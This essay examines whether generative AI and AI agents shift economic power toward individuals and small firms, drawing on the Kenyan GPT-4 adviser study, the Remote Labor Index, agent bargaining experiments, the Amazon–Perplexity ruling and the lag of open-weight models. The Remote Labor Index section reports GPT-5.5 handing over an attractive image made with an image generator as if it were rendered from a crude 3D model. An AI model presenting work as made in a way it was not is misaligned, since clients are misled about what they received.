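Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs running small businesses, from fast-food outlets to poultry farms. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and most made between $15 and $340 a month. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group unlimited use of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered each question sent over WhatsApp with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. The adviser cost a few dollars per person, whereas most training programmes cost hundreds.

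Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But owners who had been performing below the median before the experiment did nearly 10 percent worse with AI, while those above it did about 15 percent better. The loss is more certain than the gain, because chance alone would produce a loss that large less than 1 percent of the time and a gain that large about 7 percent of the time.

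The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The researchers had first thought that the weaker owners asked about harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation. They explain in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, alongside ideas suited to their own business. The weaker owners were more likely to follow the generic suggestions, while the stronger owners found ideas that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café.

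A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the same advice can help one owner and hurt another. Suppose the adviser makes five suggestions. One would raise monthly profit by $20, and each of the others would lower it by $5. An owner who picks the good one with probability p gains, on average,

20p − 5(1 − p) = 25p − 5 dollars.

An owner who picks at random finds the good idea one time in five (p = 0.2) and, on average, breaks even. An owner who finds it four times in five gains $15 on average. An owner who favours the most obvious-sounding ideas, and so finds the good one one time in ten, loses an average of $2.50.

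However, past profit is a crude measure of judgment, since some of the weaker owners may have had a bad location or too little cash to carry out the better ideas. A price cut may also need more than two months to bring in customers. GPT-4 is also an old model. If a newer one made five suggestions that were all at least harmless, a user who chose poorly among them would miss a possible gain but would not harm the business.

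### From help with a task to whole projects

In all these experiments, a person did the work and AI helped. By 2026 a small firm could give AI an entire job and sometimes get back usable work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this works. Its 240 projects span fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis, and most are past jobs from freelancers found on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

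In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed 41.3 percent for the newest version.

Part of the increase came from the test setup rather than from better models. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticized the work and sent it back. But customers can get much of the same benefit, because the testers built this setup around coding agents that anyone can buy. The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to people, so 41.3 percent is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

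Cheap expertise favours individuals who buy expertise, partly at the expense of those who sell it. A shopkeeper who needs an animated advertisement can now make one with AI, but this creates new competition for the local animator, who also runs a one-person business.

### Who can judge, choose and pay

When an agent succeeds on two projects in five, the client has to work out which ones failed. One client in the index wanted a bathroom redesigned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new room, but had made it with an image generator. The picture was supposed to be rendered from a 3D model, and the client would have to open that model to find that it was crude and misshapen.

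Clients can't simply have another AI check an AI's work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human evaluators on older models, but it accepted 17.9 percent of the newer GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. Even the newest models' work needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

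AI does most to help individuals and small firms compete with large ones when a beginner can judge the result. A shop owner can test an AI-built booking app before using it. But the owner may not notice a flaw in an AI-drafted contract until there is a dispute, while a large firm has a lawyer who can check it beforehand.

Users also have to know which jobs to give to AI. In another experiment in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of product-development tasks, consultants who had started below average improved by 43 percent and the others by 17 percent, much as in the call centre. But on a business case that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without.

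How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They could finish some digital art or programming in minutes, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. People who use AI every day learn where it fails, and a big company can pay a few people to learn this for everyone else, while a sole trader may not learn of a failure until a customer points it out.

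Money matters more than it did when Karpathy wrote. Individual subscribers and large companies can both use Claude Fable 5.2, but its performance depends on how much computing it uses for each answer. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) reports that the model stands out only at high effort, where it is very expensive. O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the model achieved the leading score but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

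A sole trader can afford $26.54 for an occasional hard problem, which is far less than a professional would charge. But a company could run a hundred such tasks every working day, at a cost of more than $660,000 a year. It could also run the same task ten times and have its staff choose the best answer. That gives the company an advantage when the two compete directly, for instance by bidding for the same contract.

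A sole trader who just needs a decent website loses little if a larger company has a better one. Prices are also falling. Anthropic, for example, charges a fifth less per token for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version. Karpathy's condition no longer holds at the top of the market, but the help an individual can afford keeps improving.

### More businesses, but few employers

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects many individuals to take advantage of cheap expertise. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports an August interview in which he predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses than we have ever seen", though he admitted that it would come more slowly than he had once thought. OpenAI would like to sell its products to these businesses, so Altman has a commercial interest in the prediction.

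American figures partly support him. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) cites a research note by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which counted 5.6 million applications to start a business in 2025. Applications had risen by 24 percent since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and had grown fastest in the industries most exposed to AI. In July, International Business Times' *AI Revolution Helps Fuel Surge In US Small Business Formation* (2026) reported record numbers, which economists attributed partly to lower start-up costs. By October, applications had reached half a million for the seventh month in a row, according to Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026).

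But business applications rose more during the pandemic, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, and chatbots had nothing to do with that increase. The pattern across industries is better evidence of AI's effect than the total. Still, people in industries exposed to AI may be starting businesses either because AI helps them do so or because it has made jobs harder to find.

An application is also only a request for a tax number. The US Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* gives 501,609 applications for October 2026 and projects that 27,867 of them, or 5.6 percent, will lead to a business with employees within a year. Altman's supporters could reply that founders with AI don't need to hire, and Kim and Koning found that start-ups built around AI were smaller than others. But many of the rest will be side jobs or will never open, and the projection doesn't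 separate these from successful one-person companies.

The number of small firms can also grow without large ones losing ground. A million new one-person businesses with annual sales of $50,000 each would together sell $50 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Walmart sells. The smallest American firms are also less likely than large ones to use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey. Better evidence for Altman's forecast would be a rise in the number of one-person firms that survive for several years and support their owners, along with a larger share of total sales for small firms. Still, someone who can earn a living without a boss has more control over their life, even if the market is as concentrated as before.

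### Who keeps the gain?

Mazeika and colleagues propose a way to measure how much money AI saves on a fixed set of projects. For each project, the client uses whichever is cheaper, the freelancer or an AI that can do the job. "Autoflation" is the resulting fall in cost:

1 − (total cost of the cheapest successful options) / (total cost of the freelancers).

If four projects would each cost $200 and an AI can do only one of them, for $40, the total cost falls from $800 to $640, so autoflation is 20 percent. Autoflation measures the size of the saving, but who gets the $160 depends on competition.

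Suppose a freelancer pays $40 for AI to do that project and, for simplicity, spends no time checking it. While few other freelancers do the same, she can keep charging $200 and pocket the $160 difference. Once they all do, they undercut one another until the price is close to $40, and the clients keep the saving. Some clients will use the AI directly. But if only one company's model can do the job, that company can raise its fee from $40 to nearly $200 and take most of the saving.

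There is little direct evidence on how the gains from AI are divided, but past innovations suggest that customers will get most of them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that consumers got most of the rest. Something similar may have happened in Kenya, where part of what the weaker owners lost by cutting their prices presumably went to their customers.

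Freelancers and small firms can keep more of the gains from AI if they have something it doesn't supply, such as a good reputation, a licence or the judgment to catch its mistakes. Employees have a harder time, because their employer usually owns the extra output. They benefit if they can use their new abilities to get a raise or a better job, which is difficult when everyone else has them too.

Model developers have made little profit so far. Anthropic is roughly breaking even despite its rapid growth, and its leads have not lasted long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's November comparison, beating the record that Anthropic's Fable 5 had set a few months earlier. But Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, and if that lead lasted, Anthropic could charge more.

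A developer can have a lot of control over its customers without making much money from them. Anthropic automatically sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models, and customers whose legitimate work suffers have to apply for different treatment. Fable 5 also became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic had to apologize. A one-person firm that pays a lawyer, a designer and a bookkeeper can lose one and still have the other two. If it uses one model for all three jobs, it can lose all its expert help at once. How much that matters depends on whether another company's model can take over.

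## Do personal agents and cheaper organizing strengthen people against institutions?

When a phone company overcharges a customer by $60, the customer can often get the money back by reading the contract, waiting on hold and writing a complaint. Many people don't bother, because their time is worth more to them than the likely refund. The company has staff who handle such disputes all day, so each one costs it little. Economists call the effort of using a market a transaction cost. It includes finding out prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps to them.

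Health insurance shows how much people leave uncontested. The research organization KFF found that insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, denied about 73 million claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of these denials, but won 44 percent of their appeals to the insurers. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so appeals of the other denials would have succeeded less often, but it's hard to believe that nearly all of them would have failed.

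In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will dramatically lower transaction costs because an agent's time is cheap. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once, or start negotiating next summer's rent in January and continue for months. The researchers expect people to adopt agents early in markets where the other side has more experience, as when a family buys a house once a decade. They also expect agents to change what people think is "worth doing".

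### When a dispute becomes worth having

Let D be the amount in dispute, p the chance of winning and c the cost of contesting it. Contesting pays, on average, if

pD > c.

Suppose the customer has an even chance of recovering the $60, but trying would take two hours of their time, which they value at $20 an hour. They would give up $40 worth of time to gain an average of $30, so they let it go. If an agent does the work and the customer spends a few minutes checking it, the cost of contesting the charge, c, might fall to $3. With p as the chance of success, the smallest charge worth contesting, c/p, then drops from $80 to $6.

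OpenAI sells its Dots, which are agents that keep working after the user closes the app, partly for jobs like this. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that the price of a television its user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, requests a refund. The example is an advertisement and doesn't show how often Dots succeed. Until December 2026, a Dot on a personal account required a plan that started at $100 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). It now comes with the $20 plan. A subscriber who used it only for $60 disputes and won half of them would need eight disputes a year to cover the subscription.

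Cheap disputes don't necessarily stop the overcharging. If a share s of overcharged customers complain, and each complaint costs the company $15 to handle, it keeps on average

60 − s(60p + 15) dollars

per overcharged customer. At even odds, that is $57.75 if 5 percent complain and $33 if 60 percent do. Even if everybody complained, the company would still be $15 ahead. If customers won nine times in ten, overcharging would lose money once about 87 percent complained. Agents return money to the people who use them, but if a refund is the worst that can happen, the company may carry on. Deterring it takes a fine, a regulator or customers who act together.

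### Agents on both sides

Companies can use agents too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with one another over real cars, electronics and houses for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also had a budget, and the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

Some of the results, as average discounts from the retail price, were

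- strong buyer, strong seller: 6.1 percent
- weak buyer, strong seller: 3.0 percent
- strong buyer, weak seller: 17.4 percent

The strong model here is DeepSeek-R1 and the weak one is the much older GPT-3.5. Buyers with a weak agent paid 1 to 2 percent more in total than buyers with a strong one, which would be up to about $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with a weak agent took in 7 to 14 percent less. The average payment ranged from $1.2 million to $1.5 million, depending on the pair of models, so houses must account for most of these totals.

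The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, but changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. A shop therefore gains more from a better agent than its customer does, and it can spread the cost over thousands of sales. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who use a small model on their phone to bargain against a merchant's large model in a data centre.

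Weaker agents also made mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. Some told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer sometimes paid more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in nearly 12 percent of cases.

These models are old, but a gap in ability can still matter when both agents are good. In Project Deal, which Anthropic published in 2026, 69 of its employees each gave a Claude agent $100 to spend and let it trade their belongings, and the agents made 186 deals. Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. The people with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one didn't notice that they were worse off. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found a different weakness in a simulated market called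 Magentic Marketplace. Buyers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so responding quickly helped sellers more than offering better quality.

But for most people, the alternative to a weak agent is no agent. Even GPT-3.5 negotiated 3 percent off against a strong seller, while someone who dislikes haggling pays the sticker price. The danger is greater if companies stop offering reasonable prices to people who don't bargain. Shahidi and colleagues expect some firms to respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, and others to set personalized prices using what agents reveal about their users.

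### Shops that refuse outside agents

An agent also needs access to the shops and platforms it deals with. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for its user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop or platform lends to its visitors. The bowling-shoe agent often works more smoothly, but it may steer people toward whatever suits the platform, and it won't mention a better price elsewhere. Andrey Fradkin, a co-author, discloses in the paper that he works for Amazon.

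Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has become the main test of whether people can use their own AI agents on a company's platform. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop while logged in to the user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

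On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw the order out. The law punishes a person who accesses a computer without permission. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary shoppers. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling as protection for anyone who builds tools that let people use websites in new ways. Amazon asked for reconsideration, but the court refused in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

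The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve anyone's agent. The court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon can also block agents. On 20 September it blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, after asking Meta to keep Muse off the site. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. The Perplexity ruling might also protect Muse less, because Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, whereas the judges stressed that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own machines.

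Amazon has some good reasons to be careful about outside agents. Agents make mistakes with other people's money, and a shop may have to handle the refunds. But Amazon also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers. Some of those retailers complained to The Information about out-of-date listings, though Amazon lets them opt out. If only the largest shop can block outside agents while its own agent buys from other shops' sites, agents will strengthen it against both customers and smaller shops.

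Retailers that block agents may lose customers who like using them. By November some retailers accepted shopping agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Amazon can risk losing those customers more easily than a small shop can. Businesses with scarce goods have even less to lose. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and tables at popular restaurants will fill up anyway.

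### Whom does the agent serve?

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that personal agents can decentralize power. In an interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about the other risks people discuss, and that putting AI in everybody's hands gives people power and creates checks and balances. Muse is Meta's attempt to do this. It has a free version, which Meta expects to be enough for most people, and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month.

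Someone has to pay for the computing that personal agents use. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse carries no advertising but Meta is looking for revenue from commerce. Zuckerberg has said Meta plans to take a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes a report by the newsletter Platformer. If the cut were 2 percent, Meta would earn $16 when Muse bought its user an $800 television, and nothing when Muse advised them to keep the old one.

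Human agents respond to such incentives. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found in 2008 that American estate agents selling their own houses waited about ten days longer than they did for clients, and got nearly 4 percent more. On a client's house, the agent does all the extra work but gets only a small share of the extra money. The company that trains a software agent might also want a commission. OpenAI's incentive is better to the extent that its revenue comes from subscriptions, because people have a reason to keep paying for a Dot that saves them money. But Dots can also make purchases through OpenAI's payment service, ChatGPT Wallet, and the company could later charge shops for those purchases.

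MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that someone who is happy with an agent's deal can't see whether it was the best offer or whether the agent favoured a sponsored product. Users could check by occasionally giving the same request to two companies' agents and comparing the results. This check works while people can easily switch agents, which becomes harder as an agent builds up years of memory about them.

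Zuckerberg has promised a "fully private mode" in which even Meta cannot see a person's information. Privacy matters here because Muse needs access to things like email, bank accounts and health apps, which SiliconANGLE notes is far more than Facebook or Instagram have access to. At launch, each user's agent ran on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and Meta could use people's queries unless they opted out. Meta aimed to release a confidential version by the end of 2026.

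If it works, a private mode would stop Meta from reading its users' secrets or handing them to a government, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent pursues the users' interests. A financial adviser can keep a client's secrets and still recommend the fund that pays the adviser a commission. Meta would still write the software, choose its defaults and decide whom to serve.

### Why groups fail to organize

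A user with a loyal agent still bargains alone. A landlord with 10,000 tenants loses little rent if one of them leaves, however well that tenant's agent argues, but can't afford to lose half of them. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people in this position often fail to act together. If a campaign wins lower rents for everybody, tenants who did nothing benefit as much as those who did the work, so each would rather leave the work to others.

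Suppose success would save each of the 10,000 tenants $200, and one more volunteer raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The volunteer's effort is worth $2,000 to the tenants together but only 20 cents to the volunteer. A volunteer who cares only about the money will stay at home if an evening's work costs them $30, and will still stay at home if AI cuts the work to a few minutes worth $2. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or some benefit reserved for members, such as a union's legal help. Small groups with a lot at stake can organize more easily, which is why a few sugar producers can out-lobby millions of people who eat sugar.

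AI helps more by reducing how many volunteers a campaign needs. Someone has to find the other tenants, compare their leases, translate notices into five languages, write to the council and track the replies. That used to take an office with paid staff. One stubborn tenant with an agent might now do most of it, and any building of 10,000 people probably has at least one person who cares about more than their own $200.

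Agents could also ease people's fear of acting alone. A tenant might promise to withhold rent only if 3,000 others do, and software could collect the promises and release them all at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make such commitments much easier to enforce. But the tenants must still believe that the others will hold firm when the eviction letters arrive. Similarly, an agent can draft a strike notice in seconds, but the workers may still have to go without wages for a month. Agents also can't make people trust one another, which people often learn to do by working together on the tasks AI would take over. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that protests organized quickly online often fell apart at their first hard decision because the participants had never built a way to make decisions together.

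Using an agent can also add a risk, since the company that runs it may hold a record of the plans. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. An employer or a government could seek such records for worse reasons.

### Finding out what a group wants

Groups also fail because their members disagree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on whether a language model could help. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people wrote their views on a divisive British political question. One model drafted statements that the group might endorse, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose a statement, the members criticized it, and the first model revised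 it.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. The mediators were ordinary participants whom the researchers paid to do well, not professionals, so the result is little evidence that the machine could replace a skilled mediator. The machine could, however, work with many more groups at once than a skilled mediator could.

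Governments and parties have since used related tools with far more people. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. Google's Jigsaw unit used language models to sort and summarize the results. At least 80 percent of those who voted on an idea supported it in more than half of cases. This was good evidence that people who argue about national politics agree on many local issues. The exercise gave residents no new power, though, because officials could still ignore the results.

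In 2025, the engineer Takahiro Anno founded Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to collect and sort suggestions from the public. It won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. The party's message or other factors may have mattered more to voters than its software. Still, a group of newcomers with little money gained voting power in parliament within a year, which is a more convincing sign of decentralized power than a well-attended consultation.

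### When anyone can send a million letters

Officials take letters seriously partly because writing them takes effort. Once software can write them, a thousand letters may come from a thousand worried residents or from one person. This problem is older than language models. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal American internet rules were fake. The broadband industry, which supported the repeal, had paid for 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed it had submitted 7.7 million.

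AI makes fake public comments harder to spot because it can word each one differently. In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality regulator rejected limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a consultant had organized the campaign on CiviClick, a platform that uses AI, and that some of the people the regulator contacted said they hadn't sent the comments submitted under their names. We can't know whether the comments changed the vote. The case shows that industries as well as residents can buy tools for cheap organizing, and industries can afford more of them.

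Giving both sides the same tools can still shift the balance of power between them. A tenants' group that could never afford a lawyer gains more from its first competent legal letter than the landlord gains from another one. Money matters more when volume counts, as in public comment campaigns, or when both sides already have good advice.

Large numbers of genuine messages also cause trouble. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, limited scientists to six grant applications a year from September 2025, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round, apparently with AI's help. The volunteers behind curl, a program that moves data across the internet, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because AI-written nonsense was wasting their time. An institution that wants fewer complaints can use the same problem as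 an excuse to restrict them. If the phone company or a regulator charged $30 to hear a complaint, the fee would cancel the expected gain for a customer with an even chance of recovering $60, even if an agent did the work.

A flood of cases gives people leverage when the institution has to pay for each one and can't block them. Many American companies make customers settle disputes through private arbitration, which stops them from suing as a group. The companies usually pay most of the fees. Lawyers exploited this by filing more than 75,000 individual demands against Amazon over recordings made by its Alexa speakers, and in 2021 Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement and let customers go to court. AI agents could make such campaigns far easier to organize. Arbitration bodies have since cut the fees companies face when thousands of people file together, which shows how quickly institutions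 can change rules that hurt them.

### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that writers, researchers, journalists and ordinary users pool the rights to their information, which AI companies need, and let a trusted organization bargain for them. The organization could negotiate payment, what developers may use the information for, and what developers must report.

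They argue that people who produce information struggle to get paid, because competition drives the price of a good toward the cost of making one more copy, which for information is almost nothing. Whoever has enough capital to gather and exploit everyone's information keeps most of its value. In their view, AI makes this worse by extracting more value from anything public. At the extreme, they fear a "capital singularity", in which one or a few organizations hold nearly all economic power. They doubt that open models would prevent this, because closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open model also takes capital.

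In the Chinchilla formula, the part of a model's error due to limited data is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of training data. This suggests why a coalition of data suppliers would have more leverage than its members separately. Suppose ten groups each supply a tenth of the data. If one withdraws, this part of the error rises by about 3 percent, which the developer will hardly notice. If nine withdraw together, it rises by about 90 percent, more than three times as much as nine 3 percent increases added together. For the same reason, a coalition that represents only a few percent of writers would have little leverage.

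Developers also keep the data they have already collected, so in practice a coalition could withhold only new work. If the coalition raised its price, a member could leave and sell separately, or developers could train on text generated by other models. A coalition that sets a common price can also look like an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to state that antitrust law permits these coalitions, and ask researchers to develop better ways to measure what each dataset contributes to a model.

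Authors have already won money from an AI company by suing together. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the case gives authors little leverage over a developer that buys one copy of each book. The lawsuit got around Olson's free-rider problem because a class action covers everyone affected unless they opt out. The coalitions that Vincent and colleagues propose would have to persuade each author to join.

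## Can open-weight models prevent a monopoly at the frontier?

An AI developer's customers have more bargaining power when they can switch to another model that meets their needs. An open-weight model is an unusually dependable alternative because nobody can withdraw it once it has been released.

### What a downloadable rival changes

Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition among them keeps its price near the cost of running it. A closed developer can then charge more only to the extent that its model is better. Suppose a customer values a closed model's work on a task at $10, and an open model's work at $8. If the open model costs $2, the customer gains $6 by using it, so the closed developer can charge at most $4. Without a rival, it could charge almost $10.

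Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's own service. That is half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Closed developers also compete with one another, so it's hard to say how much of the pressure on prices comes from open models. The savings can be much larger for many routine tasks, where cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

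A dominant company can often get rid of a competitor by buying it or outlasting it, but this works less well when the competitor has released its models' weights. If a larger company bought Moonshot and shut it down, K3.1 Pro would stay on every server that had a copy, and other companies could keep selling access to it.

But the copy would become outdated, and few of its users could afford to train a successor, or even run the largest models themselves. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, so most users rent it from a company with a data centre. Open weights therefore protect customers from a monopoly only while someone keeps releasing new models close enough to the frontier.

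### How far behind are open models?

The open-closed lag is how long the best open-weight model takes to match a level of capability that a closed model reached earlier. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months, largely because people measure different things.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Raschka measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score,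 368.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so its length depends on when someone measures it and on what counts as a release. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, and counting from then would cut the initial lag from 64 days to 52.

An average over several months avoids some of this. Epoch AI found in May that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, at 150, and GPT-5.5, at 158. Individual scores are quite uncertain. For Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April, Epoch AI gives a range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

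Open models lag further behind closed ones when developers can't see the test questions in advance. In data from the first half of 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private ones. The lag is measured from when a closed model first passes a given score, such as 40 percent, to when an open model does. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open models train more heavily on public test questions, or on tasks like them. Part of the difference may also come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions away from a model's developer, testers often run open models through other hosting companies, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly.

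Open models also seem to be further behind in cybersecurity, which here means finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, when the best open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it 4 to 7 months behind. On narrow tasks it performed like a closed model from February 2026, and on longer exercises like one from November 2025. AISI had found earlier open models 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

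All these estimates are backward-looking. How long open models will take to match today's best closed model is a separate question that requires a forecast, as the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The estimates also leave out models that developers haven't released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos 114 days before it released Fable 5, the first public version. If a similar delay applied to Anthropic's latest models, K3.1 Pro would be about seven months behind what the company was using internally, rather than three.

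Cloutier and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis divided the history of language models into three eras and used benchmarks suited to each to measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. Open models did not overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, until July 2024. They took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, and less than five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which made agents reliable. The time to catch up roughly halved with each era. This trend is encouraging for open models, but it rests on only three data points, and closed developers had released better models by the time open models caught up in each era.

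### Why followers haven't fallen further behind

The lag is surprisingly short given how much less computing power the followers have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

A simple formula shows how a large disadvantage can produce a short and stable lag. Let R be the leader's advantage in computing, and let e be the factor by which followers reduce their need for computing by learning from the leader. If the leader's effective computing, which includes gains from better methods, grows by a factor of g each year, the lag in years is

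log(R/e) / log(g).

In an invented example, the leader has ten times the follower's computing (R = 10), and both sides' computing grows tenfold a year (g = 10). A follower that learns nothing from the leader is then one year behind. If it can get the same result with a third of the computing (e = 3), it is about six months behind. The lag stays at about six months while both sides grow at the same rate, but returns to a year if the leader's advantage in computing rises to thirtyfold.

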